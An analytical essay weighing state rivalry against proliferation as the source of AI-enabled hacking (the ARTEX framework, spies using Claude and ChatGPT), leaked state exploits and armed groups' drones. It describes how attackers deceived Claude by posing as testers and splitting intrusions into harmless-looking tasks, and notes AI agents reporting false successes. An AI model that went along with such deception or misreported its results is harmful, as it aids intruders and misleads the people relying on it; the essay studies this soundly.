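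Li withdrew the program on 8 October. In a GitHub statement described in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026), Li denied any part in the attacks, said they were contrary to the program's purpose and said that ARTEX would become closed-source. By then, other GitHub users had copied ("forked") the project to their own accounts more than 12,000 times.

The largest known attacks came after the withdrawal. Later in October, Microsoft linked ARTEX to a compromise of ConnectWise, whose software helps IT firms manage their customers' computers. A break-in at such a supplier can expose all of its customers, and the attackers tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of them. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the hackers gained administrator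 privileges on some of the systems they targeted.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a second state-linked campaign, by a group with ties to China that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. The group connected ARTEX to DeepSeek and another commercial model and targeted more than 200 organisations. It used one control server to attack targets in at least 14 countries over 11 days, and it gained deep access to the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. CrowdStrike is the only source for these findings, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that no government or victim had confirmed them.

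Other users seem to have been after money. On 4 November, India's cyber agency warned that a group it calls Crafty Falcon was attacking financial and cryptocurrency firms with ARTEX and two similar frameworks. Amazon found hackers using ARTEX to steal the digital keys that customers use to reach AI models. The hackers then used the stolen keys to get the computing they needed to find more. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) covers a related method that Microsoft reported on 5 November. Attackers used ARTEX and similar tools to search public code for credentials that programmers had left there by accident, then used those credentials to break into the organisations they belonged to.

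The FBI's first alert, published on 13 November, listed ten sectors under attack: finance, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, health care, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. Some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026), an FBI official told ABC News that ARTEX did not appear to be connected to that month's outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency.

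In its second notice, on 5 December, the FBI extended the warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools and added law enforcement to the list of targets. It called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The notice uses the term "super intelligence" because American agencies now have to call AI that. The FBI announced no arrests and did not name any victims or culprits. Earlier that week the American cyber defence agency, CISA, had said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

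Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view on 24 November. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of hacking frameworks, cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial models. It also found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new.

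### Who built it, and how it reached the attackers

The route test clearly favours the proliferation explanation. Neither the FBI nor the NCSC describes a government giving ARTEX to anyone. The attackers downloaded the framework themselves, then rented, stole or downloaded a model to use with it.

The variation between cases supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Neither the Indian nor the Amazon findings depend on state sponsorship. The thief in South Korea also appears to have had no state sponsor, but CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence in that judgement, and the same hacker can work both for a government and for personal profit.

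The published accounts of ARTEX contain no evidence that the Chinese state funded Li or directed the work. According to these accounts, ARTEX won a September contest for hacking agents hosted by Baidu, a technology company. The prize came after ARTEX was published, so it cannot have paid for the first version, though the prospect of such contests may have encouraged its development. The lack of evidence for a government link is only weak evidence against one, because most of the coverage is about the attacks rather than Li's finances, and a security service that paid a freelancer would presumably hide the payments. Still, the arms-race explanation needs some positive evidence that rivalry produced the tool, and none has appeared so far.

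Li's motive is harder to judge. The statement about authorised testing came after the attacks, when any developer would want to say the same. Reputation is a plausible motive for a security engineer who publishes free tools and enters them in contests. Li also maintains ScopeSentry, a platform for finding weak points in networks. Profit probably explains ARTEX PRO, the paid version now in circulation. Li has not publicly mentioned a rival state.

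### Whether the release caused the rise

The order of events also fits the spread of the technology as an explanation. Li released ARTEX in July or August, the FBI reports that attackers were using it from August, and the rise in attacks reported by the NCSC began in September. Rivalry between the United States and China was already intense in the spring, so it does not by itself explain why attacks rose in the autumn, though it may have helped make the rise possible.

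This timing calls for caution, partly because other things changed besides the release. Similar frameworks, such as PentAGI and Cairn, were already online before June, and the models these programs use keep getting better and cheaper. A rise that began in September could be due as much to a better model as to a better framework.

ARTEX is also easy to notice. It produces heavy bursts of traffic and may even leave its own name in a victim's records. A hacker who used AI less conspicuously in 2025 might have passed for one working without it. Part of the increase may therefore come from defenders recognising more attacks as AI-assisted, just as a new reporting law can raise the number of recorded attacks. The official figures don't show how much of the increase this explains. The FBI gives no number of incidents, and "marked" could describe increases of very different sizes. Switzerland's cyber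 agency has confirmed only five attacks involving AI agents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

### What the takedown tested

Of 8,427 ARTEX consoles visible on the public internet between 1 June and 24 November, 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after Li withdrew the program. This statistic has come to represent the takedown's failure, and several sites now repeat it, usually crediting The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The count comes from Intezer, a security company, which searched internet scan records from another company, Validin. Every copy of ARTEX shows the same browser icon, including the translated and renamed versions, and Intezer counted the addresses where that icon appeared.

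A console is the control panel from which somebody runs ARTEX, so the number of consoles doesn't measure the number of attacks or attackers. Many consoles belong to researchers studying the program or to professionals testing their clients' defences. Intezer also counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server counts twice. This could inflate the total substantially, because the median console stayed reachable for only 8 days.

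*ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) presents a single snapshot from Censys, another company that scans the internet, which got smaller numbers. About 650 of the 1,465 hosts Censys found were in two blocks of identically configured servers and could well belong to very few people.

| Count | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Intezer, all addresses with a console | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |
| Intezer, first seen after the takedown | 8 October to 24 November | 7,596 |
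| Intezer, online at some point in the last week | Late November | about 4,200 |
| Censys, all hosts | 5 November | 1,465 |
| Censys, leaving out the two identical blocks | 5 November | about 815 |

(The FBI's first alert has a figure of over 1,600 for early November, but Greig traces it to Censys, so it is not an independent check.)

Censys also looked for signs of bad intent and found at least one other program that it classes as a threat on 155 of its hosts, or 10.6%. The share of attackers could be lower than this, because the category includes other penetration-testing tools and even Li's own ScopeSentry, which an honest tester might also run. It could also be higher, because attackers may control some of the hosts on which Censys saw no other such program.

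The count can also understate the threat, because it leaves out consoles behind a firewall and because one console can do a great deal of damage. Vapor Panda attacked targets in 14 countries from a single server. If the number of consoles doubled, the number of attacks might stay about the same, double, or grow tenfold.

The count does show fairly well that the takedown failed to stop the program from spreading. Fewer than 10 new consoles a week appeared in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the takedown. Somebody put an English translation on GitHub the same day Li removed the original, and by 24 November users had copied it more than 6,900 times.

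ARTEX was already growing fast before the takedown, so we can't conclude that the takedown caused the growth. Subtracting the later consoles leaves 831 that appeared before 8 October. At August's rate, only a few dozen of these can date from the summer, so an average of well over 100 a week must have appeared in September and early October. Reports of the South Korean attacks also publicized ARTEX widely at about the time Li withdrew it, and people who learned of it from the news could still find a copy.

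The episode is a poor test of what happens when the technology is removed. Li took down one download page, but thousands of copies remained, so attackers never had to do without ARTEX. This shows that nobody can recall a popular open-source program after its release, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if Li had never released it. Some attackers would surely have used PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI or another rival, since Censys found CyberStrikeAI on 70 of the hosts that ran ARTEX. But ARTEX is by far the most widely deployed of these frameworks despite being the newest, which suggests that the substitutes were less attractive. The episode also can't show how much of the threat would remain without rivalry between states, since that rivalry did not change in October.

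### The case for rivalry

A defender of the arms-race explanation has two replies. The first is that the most serious known users of ARTEX work for a state, or at least in its interests. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda were behind the two largest campaigns, and Vapor Panda's targets included semiconductor firms, defence companies and foreign ministries, as one would expect if great powers were competing.

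This shows that rivalry explains some of the attacks, but it is less clear that it explains any of the asymmetric ones. A group aligned with China that breaks into a Latin American foreign ministry is hardly the weaker party. The South Korean theft is a much better example of the threat people worry about, and it shows the least sign of state involvement. The state groups also got ARTEX the way everybody else did, by downloading it for free from the internet. In this instance, the capability spread from an individual developer to groups that work for a state, rather than from a state to the public.

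The second reply is stronger. ARTEX can do nothing without a model, and rivalry between the United States and China may be part of the reason capable open models exist. If so, state competition helped produce the component that no single engineer could have made. On this view, Li only built a convenient way to use a model that others had spent heavily to develop.

The strength of this reply depends on whether attackers needed open models, and the autumn's cases suggest that some did not. The South Korean attacker used Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not release. The thieves in the Amazon case stole their access, and Censys found 43 ARTEX hosts running software that manages or resells access to AI models. DeepSeek's popularity is ambiguous evidence, because attackers can also pay to use its models on the company's servers, in which case they do not benefit directly from the published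 weights. Without open models, attackers would probably have paid more and met more refusals, and they would have depended on companies that can close their accounts. That would have been a real obstacle for a poor or careless group, but not for one that relied on stolen keys.

### Whether this is a new threat at all

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that AI has created much of a new threat. The NCSC says that these frameworks use tools that typical attackers already had, and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Wiz also found no new techniques, and most of the attempts it observed failed. Even with these frameworks, people still choose the targets. Researchers at the security company Check Point watched ARTEX's agents run large attacks for a few hundred dollars, but the agents also made mistakes and reported successes that had not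 happened.

CrowdStrike's own figures give the sceptics some support. Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations, but The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports confirmed activity inside only nine, or less than 5%. There may have been other intrusions that CrowdStrike could not confirm.

But a low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little effort. Suppose a small gang can attack ten companies a year by hand and succeeds one time in twenty. It can expect one success every two years. If software lets the same gang attack 200 companies a year at the same success rate, it can expect ten successes a year. The gang does twenty times the damage with the same people, though no single attack is more sophisticated. Asymmetry depends on how much harm an actor can do with its resources, so speed and scale are enough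 to increase it. The sceptics are right that the attacks are old, but I think they are wrong if they infer that the threat has not changed.

The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once, which goes further than the NCSC's description of a tool that makes existing attackers faster, cheaper and more thorough. Both may be right, but the NCSC's account implies more attacks from the same attackers, while the FBI's implies many more attackers. The known cases fit the NCSC's description better. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda are not beginners, and CrowdStrike's reported judgement of the South Korean attacker covers language and motive but not skill. A serious intrusion by someone who plainly could not have managed it without the software would be good evidence for the FBI's claim, but neither of the two campaigns singled out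 in the FBI's first alert clearly meets that test.

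## Hacking tools built by states, and states that use commercial AI

ARTEX passed from a private engineer to state-backed groups. The arms-race explanation predicts the reverse, in which a government builds an offensive tool, loses control of it, and others use it. The best-documented case of this is EternalBlue, which caused most of its damage in 2017. EternalBlue involved no AI, but it is a useful comparison because nobody seriously doubts that a state built it.

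### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It worked over a network and needed no mistake by the victim, so an infected machine could attack the next one by itself. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used the tool for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, reportedly after the NSA learned of a theft and warned the company. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool online.

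WannaCry followed on 12 May. This ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Hospitals and surgeries in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, hidden in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and victims who paid could not get their files back. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

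WannaCry gives unusually clear evidence of how much the NSA's work mattered. The security company Symantec found that the attackers had used an almost identical version in February, March and April 2017, which spread with stolen passwords instead of the NSA's EternalBlue tool. That version reached only a small number of organisations. The attackers may have wanted those early attacks to stay small, but the main change before the global outbreak was the addition of EternalBlue. The NSA's contribution to NotPetya is harder to judge because NotPetya also stole passwords as it spread, so it could infect machines that had Microsoft's fix.

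The arms-race explanation accounts well for EternalBlue's origin, since spying on foreign powers is the NSA's job. It is less clear whether it also explains how the tool spread. Anybody could download EternalBlue once it was public, which looks like ordinary proliferation, but the Shadow Brokers, who published it, have not been identified. Many analysts suspect Russian intelligence. If they are right, publishing the tool was itself a move by one state against another.

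States also carried out both WannaCry and NotPetya. WannaCry still fits the definition of an asymmetric threat, because North Korea is far weaker than the countries it harmed and seems to have collected only about $140,000 in ransom while causing at least hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. NotPetya does not fit well, because Russia was attacking a smaller neighbour. But ordinary criminals did benefit from the leak. By early 2018, one group had used EternalBlue to help build Smominru, a network of more than 500,000 hijacked Windows machines that secretly mined cryptocurrency.

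### Coruna, from spies to thieves

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a similar case, an exploit kit for iPhones. An exploit kit is a package that identifies a visitor's device and picks the right attack for it. The kit, Coruna, contains 23 exploits in five complete chains, which together cover iPhone software versions from September 2019 to December 2023. Opening a web page is enough to start the attack. One exploit breaks into the browser, and others defeat the phone's remaining protections until the attacker controls the core of the operating system.

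Google saw three kinds of users deploy an iPhone hacking kit in 2025. In February, a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using parts of the kit against selected targets. By the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had hidden it in compromised Ukrainian websites to attack only selected iPhone users in one area. At the end of the year, Google found it on a large set of fake Chinese financial sites run by criminals, who attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited. The mobile security firm iVerify called this the first known mass attack on iPhones, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026).

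Several pieces of evidence suggest the kit came from the United States, but they vary in quality. Google found that the developers documented their code in native English, which is weak evidence. TechCrunch then reported that two former employees of L3Harris, an American military contractor, said its hacking division, Trenchant, had built at least part of the kit. Both spoke anonymously, but Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* notes that they were familiar with the company's iPhone tools.

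The best technical evidence links Coruna to an earlier spying campaign but does not identify a country. In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered Operation Triangulation, which had infected the iPhones of dozens of its employees. Coruna attacks two of the same flaws. That alone is weak evidence of a link, because the details were public and other researchers had written exploits for them. But Kaspersky's *Coruna* reports that one of the kit's exploits is an updated version of the Triangulation code. The updated exploit checks for processors and software that came out after Apple had fixed the flaws it attacks. These checks are useless in that exploit, but they would make sense if its developers compiled it from the same source code as the kit's newer exploits. Kaspersky (2026) is therefore confident that the same author wrote the core exploits in both Triangulation and Coruna.

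Russia's security service blamed American intelligence for Triangulation in 2023, and one of TechCrunch's sources linked Coruna to that campaign. If these accounts are right, a contractor built the tool for Western governments, somebody used it against people in Russia, and suspected Russian spies later used it against Ukrainians. This would be a clear case of rivalry producing a capability, but Kaspersky has not blamed any state for Triangulation.

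How the Coruna kit leaked is still unknown. The leading theory involves Peter Williams, a former general manager of Trenchant. According to daily.dev's summary of the reporting, *US military contractor likely built iPhone hacking tools used by Russian spies*, Williams was sentenced to seven years in prison for selling eight hacking tools to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, for $1.3 million. The timing fits, since the sales ran from 2022 to 2025 and Coruna's code appears to date from around the end of 2023, but nobody has shown publicly that Coruna was among the eight tools. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, treats the American origin as settled but calls the account of the leak speculation. Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* also describes the route as unclear.

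Google suggests there is an active market for "second hand" exploits. Such a market would support both explanations, as a published leak does. The seller in the Williams case was apparently motivated by money, but a Russian broker that supplies the Russian government is hardly neutral.

Criminals have since made much more use of the kit. *DeadTag* (Helme, 2026) describes attackers who bought expired web addresses that thousands of sites still loaded for old advertising and analytics services. The attackers used these addresses to deliver Coruna and a similar kit called DarkSword. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) links more than 480 advertising domains to another operation between May and November, with targets in over 47 countries. The attackers in that operation did not write the exploits themselves. *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that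 WhatsApp will force users with vulnerable iPhones to update because of the threat.

Criminals account for most detections of iPhone spyware in iVerify's November report, according to AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026). Antipov (2026), in *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов*, puts their share at three quarters. These detections come from one company, and they are a better indication of how many people each kind of attacker targets than of who does more harm, since a spy may want only one minister's phone while a thief will target anyone's.

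The thieves also changed what the kit does after it gets in. Google found that their version searches notes for phrases such as "bank account" and steals from at least 18 cryptocurrency and wallet apps. Its log messages are in Chinese, and some comments look as though a language model wrote them. Commercial AI may have helped criminals adapt a tool that probably began with a state. The evidence for this, which includes a few emojis, is slight, and there is no visible sign that AI was used for the break-in itself, the expensive part.

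### Chinese spies and Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the reverse case, in which a government's hackers used a company's product. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days investigating it and banning accounts.

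The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and passed them to several copies of Claude. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and testing that code. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

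Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but does not explain how it measured this. The figure covers only the work of carrying out the attacks. People chose the targets, built the software around Claude and decided what to steal. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because some of the passwords it reported did not work and some of the discoveries it presented as important were public information.

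Critics soon questioned the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that defenders could use to look for the same attackers. Google's report on Coruna, by contrast, listed dozens of web addresses, digital fingerprints of the malicious files and rules for detecting them. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also corrected its first version, which said Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude actually made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

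Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, and its report recommends using AI for cyber defence. But it also has reasons not to publicise that spies used its product to steal from other technology companies.

A year later, the doubts about whether AI could do this kind of work look mistaken, because the ARTEX attacks showed many groups using AI to do it. Attribution is still in doubt, because Anthropic gave no public evidence that the group worked for the Chinese state, and outsiders cannot check the claim.

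If the attribution is correct, the tests point fairly clearly to the spread of the technology. A private American company built the model for programmers and other customers, and the hackers got access by opening accounts and lying about who they were. Most of their other tools were open-source programs for testing security. The state's hackers did add to the capability by building the software that connected these parts, but Anthropic says they integrated existing tools rather than developing new techniques. A skilled private engineer can do that kind of work, as ARTEX later showed.

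The group also had a large intelligence apparatus behind it, according to Anthropic, but still chose a product that a foreign company could monitor and switch off. Presumably it had nothing of its own that was as good or as convenient. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) suggests that attackers do not need the best models. Only one of the cases it describes from December 2025 to August 2026 involved the company's Fable or Mythos-class models, and that case concerned the copying of a model's abilities.

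### Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two more campaigns in which governments or their contractors used commercial AI, one run from Russia and one from Iran. Both campaigns used virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, to reach ChatGPT.

The Russian operators appear to have controlled a supposed research platform in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. They recruited real employees, who wrote most of the center's material and seem not to have known whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, but also to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). During protests in Bolivia in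 May, they spread a fake recording in which a water company employee said that the government was about to cut off La Paz. The government had to deny it publicly.

The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles at about a dozen small and medium outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies.

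OpenAI grades influence campaigns from 1 to 6 according to how far their material spreads, and most score 1 or 2. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the ratings:

| Activity | Rating | Main evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian campaign in Latin America | 5 | News coverage, fact-checks and official denials |
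| Iranian articles | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Iranian social media comments | 2 | Few likes, views or replies |

The Russian score was the highest OpenAI had given to a campaign it disrupted. But a count of two million followers doesn't show how many people read the posts or were persuaded by them. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda, but leaves open whether such campaigns change public opinion. OpenAI also warns that the Russian operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, probably to impress whoever read their reports.

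The two Iranian ratings are the most informative part of the account because the same operators used the same AI for articles and comments, yet the articles spread much further. The difference was that editors at real publications had accepted the articles. The Russian campaign also relied on human employees for much of its output. AI may still have mattered to the articles. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, told NPR that it had helped the Iranians write English authentic enough to publish. OpenAI thinks both campaigns closely resembled older ones, with AI making some of the work easier. A year earlier, its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had similarly found that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods and often using several companies' models.

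In these campaigns, as in the Claude case, a company built the tool for the public, and the operators signed up while hiding where they were. OpenAI did not attribute either campaign to a government agency. It thought the Iranian activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the Russian operators showed a marked interest in Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group. The subjects nevertheless suggest state interests. A private group would have little reason of its own to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and the Iranian network published more after the war with the United States began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

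### Does rivalry supply the capability or the motive?

State rivalry can add to a threat by giving attackers the means or by giving them a reason to attack. The cases divide quite sharply on this:

| Case | Who built the main tool | How the attackers got it | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | The NSA | Publication after a leak | Money for North Korea |
| NotPetya | The NSA and Russian military intelligence | Publication after a leak, plus their own work | Damage to Ukraine |
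| Coruna, as used by criminals | Probably a US contractor | Unknown, perhaps through a broker | Cryptocurrency and passwords |
| Espionage with Claude | Anthropic | Accounts opened under false pretences | Intelligence |
| Campaigns with ChatGPT | OpenAI | Accounts opened from hidden locations | Influence over foreign opinion |

Whether rivalry between states supplies capability or only a motive matters most for explaining attackers outside government. Rivalry can explain a thief who uses Coruna for money if it supplies the capability. If it supplies only the motive, it explains why a government spies on its rivals but explains little about an extortionist who subscribes to the same AI service as that government.

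The best argument that rivalry between states still supplies the capability is that states build the parts that are hardest to replace. Coruna's developers maintained five chains of exploits across four years of Apple's software and adapted them to each new processor. Few criminal gangs could do that, and Operation Zero has offered up to $20 million for a full chain of exploits that breaks into a phone. Without EternalBlue, WannaCry was a minor nuisance. By contrast, the propagandists could have continued without ChatGPT, though more slowly and in worse English, and Claude's successes in 2025 came mostly from standard tools.

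This argument shows that governments matter, but not that rivalry between them does. Police forces buy phone exploits to investigate crime, and some governments buy them to watch journalists and dissidents at home. That demand would continue even if the great powers were completely at peace. Leaked exploits also lose value quickly. Microsoft had released its fix two months before WannaCry, and the flaws Coruna exploited were well over a year old when criminals were found using it, so the victims were mainly people who had not updated.

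On the other side, governments that could pay for their own tools are using products that American companies built for ordinary customers. This is the best evidence that rivalry now supplies mainly the motive. If the rivalry between Washington and Beijing ended, Claude and ChatGPT would still exist and criminals could still misuse them, but much of the reason for the espionage would disappear. Rivalry may also help pay for the models, but these two companies' accounts of misuse contain no evidence about why companies build them.

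The motive argument is more convincing for operations that depend on AI, but the capability argument still holds for the exploits that get attackers into a well-defended phone. This assessment would change if criminals began to produce new iPhone exploits with commercial AI, without relying on a government's earlier work. Anthropic says that Claude found and exploited flaws on its own in 2025, but its worked example is a common weakness in web servers, which is far simpler than an exploit chain like Coruna's. As late as November 2026, Roshan and Stein traced all the kits in the advertising campaign they studied to the Coruna and DarkSword families.

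## Islamic State, the Houthis and the statistics on armed groups with drones

Cheap armed drones are the other clear example of the new asymmetric threats. They are easier to trace than hacking tools because their parts travel in containers with customs papers and investigators can take the wreckage apart. Islamic State, the jihadist group that held much of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, had no state sponsor and bought hobby drones. The Houthis, who have controlled Yemen's capital since 2014, combine Iranian weapons and designs with parts that anyone can buy.

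### Islamic State's hobby drones

Islamic State began flying drones in 2013. It preferred the DJI Phantom, a Chinese camera drone popular with hobbyists, and paid a few hundred dollars for each. In *Off the Shelf*, Chávez and Swed (2020) call the programme "entirely grassroots" because the group relied on commercial products and its own modifications.

Islamic State at first used drones only to watch its enemies. In March 2016 one flew over American and Iraqi bases in northern Iraq shortly before a rocket killed an American serviceman, and some officers suspected the drone had helped aim it. Late that year the group began fitting drones with explosives. In one attack, three drones killed two Kurdish fighters and badly injured two French special forces soldiers. In January 2017 the group dropped its first bomb from a drone over Mosul, and by the spring it was carrying out 60 to 100 armed drone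 attacks a month. A surgeon in the city estimated that these attacks injured at least ten people a day. The United States admitted that it had temporarily lost tactical control of the air over the battle.

Islamic State's drones did harm far out of proportion to their price, which makes them a good example of an asymmetric threat, but they did not prevent the group from losing Mosul.

No state is known to have given the group any of this. In 2016 it captured 18 military drones, including an American Reaper and 13 Iraqi aircraft, but in most cases it did little with them except boast online. A possible exception is an Iranian Shahed-129 that insurgents flew against American forces in 2017, which some sources think Islamic State had recovered after a crash. The group fought mainly with commercial drones, even though it had military ones from several states. It also needed explosives, which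 it could not buy commercially, but after years of war neither Iraq nor Syria was short of them.

The evidence on origin, route and the supplier's motive favours the proliferation explanation. It is not quite conclusive because rival powers (the United States, Russia, Iran and Turkey) had a stake in the Syrian war. Their disagreements, though unrelated to the Phantom, may have helped Islamic State hold the territory where it kept its workshops.

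### What Iran gives the Houthis and what they buy

In 2014 the Houthis' most advanced weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles, according to the Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*. They have since launched more than 1,800 missile and drone strikes, and their drones have reached targets 2,600 kilometres away. Between October 2023 and October 2025 they carried out more than 115 complex attacks on ships in the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. Traffic through the Suez Canal fell by 70%, and the average cost of shipping a container rose from $1,660 in 2023 to nearly $6,000 in 2024, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025).

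Drones are only partly responsible for this. The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities* (2025) describes the usual method, in which armed men in small boats surround a ship, drones stop it, and ballistic missiles that could not hit a moving target then strike it.

Iran's contribution is easiest to see in intercepted shipments. In June 2025, Yemeni forces stopped a dhow, a traditional trading boat, carrying 750 tons of weapons and equipment. The UN experts report that the cargo included anti-ship missiles, a Shahed drone much like those Iran makes, and manuals in Farsi. The Century Foundation's researchers also list more than a hundred drone engines. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons by inspecting them, has documented over 800 missile and drone parts from seizures in 2024 and 2025. Its report *Analysing Houthi Missile Components*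 concludes that Iranian supply is continuing. The Jerusalem Post reports that the parts had coded labels showing which missile each belonged to, so somebody seems to have packed whole weapons as kits for assembly in Yemen. Only Iran is likely to have had Iranian anti-ship missiles to send, so these parts are strong evidence of a state sponsor.

Iran and its allies also provide training and advice. The Century Foundation documented that 30 to 40 Houthi operatives received specialised drone and missile training in Syria in 2023, and that more than 70 technicians attended a single session in Iraq in 2024. A former American commander put the number of foreign advisers in Yemen at "dozens", while Yemeni politicians who oppose the Houthis put it at more than 1,500.

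The Houthis' purchases look quite different. In January 2025, customs officers opened a consignment of "fabrics" from China and found five drone engines and five Pixhawk flight controllers. These small computers, which hobbyists and survey companies also use, keep a drone level and steer it to a set position. In May, UN inspectors in Djibouti found complete drone kits in containers from China. A cargo from August 2024 held hundreds of ordinary commercial drones. According to Conflict Armament Research's *Hydrogen-powered Houthi drones* (2025), it also contained tanks, valves and connectors for hydrogen fuel cells, each from a different Chinese manufacturer that advertises them for drones. Fuel cells could give a drone at least three times the range of a battery. The cargo lacked the part that turns hydrogen into electricity, so the Houthis may not have got hydrogen power to work.

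| | Islamic State, 2016 and 2017 | The Houthis, since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | Camera drones at a few hundred dollars each | Engines, flight controllers, carbon fibre, small drones |
| Given by a state | Nothing known | Designs, missiles, guidance systems, training |
| Reach of the drones | A few kilometres | Up to 2,600 kilometres |
| Scale of attacks | 60 to 100 armed drone attacks a month at the peak | More than 1,800 missile and drone strikes in all |

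The mix of sources seems to have shifted from Iran towards the market. A Century Foundation database covers more than 370 items from almost 140 seizures. Iran's share fell from 37.5% of the 40 items from 2015 to 2018 to 21% of those from 2021 to 2025, while China's rose from 5% to 35%. The seized items also shifted from complete weapons to materials for making arms, which accounted for more than 80% of the items in 2024 and 2025.

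Those percentages do not measure each country's share of the threat. Five per cent of 40 items is only two items. The UN experts attribute the increase in detections to ships diverting to government-held Aden after air strikes damaged the Houthi port of Hudaydah. Chinese containers that would once have gone straight to the Houthis now pass through government customs. The most important Iranian parts mostly get through, since the Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles but navies and coastguards have captured only five motors for them in the whole war. The country that made a part also may not have supplied it, because Iran can buy parts in China too.

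The Houthis could probably find another supplier of motors or carbon fibre in a few weeks, but they would have a much harder time finding another government willing to share missile designs. An arms expert who compared the group's main missiles and aerial drones with Iran's found an Iranian counterpart for every one. The long-range Sammad drones are the least certain match because nobody had seen them in Iran's own arsenal, but experts think their design is Iranian too.

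Evidence from 2026 also points to a commercial supply chain, though it doesn't rule out Iran's role. According to *تقرير فريق الخبراء الأممي* (2026) by Khabar Agency, a Yemeni outlet hostile to the Houthis, a new UN report on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, lists electric motors, batteries, sensors, satellite navigation and Pixhawk-based controllers among the components. The UN experts warn that customs categories often don't separate militarily useful products from harmless ones, and that changes in Yemen's imports can point to a risk but can't prove military use. The United Nations' *Despite Relative Calm, Yemen Conflict ‘Unresolved’, Special Envoy Tells Security Council* reports that, at a Security Council meeting in June, the United States said more than 70% of the restricted dual-use items UN inspectors had seized since January 2025 came from China. China's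 representative called the accusation "entirely unfounded".

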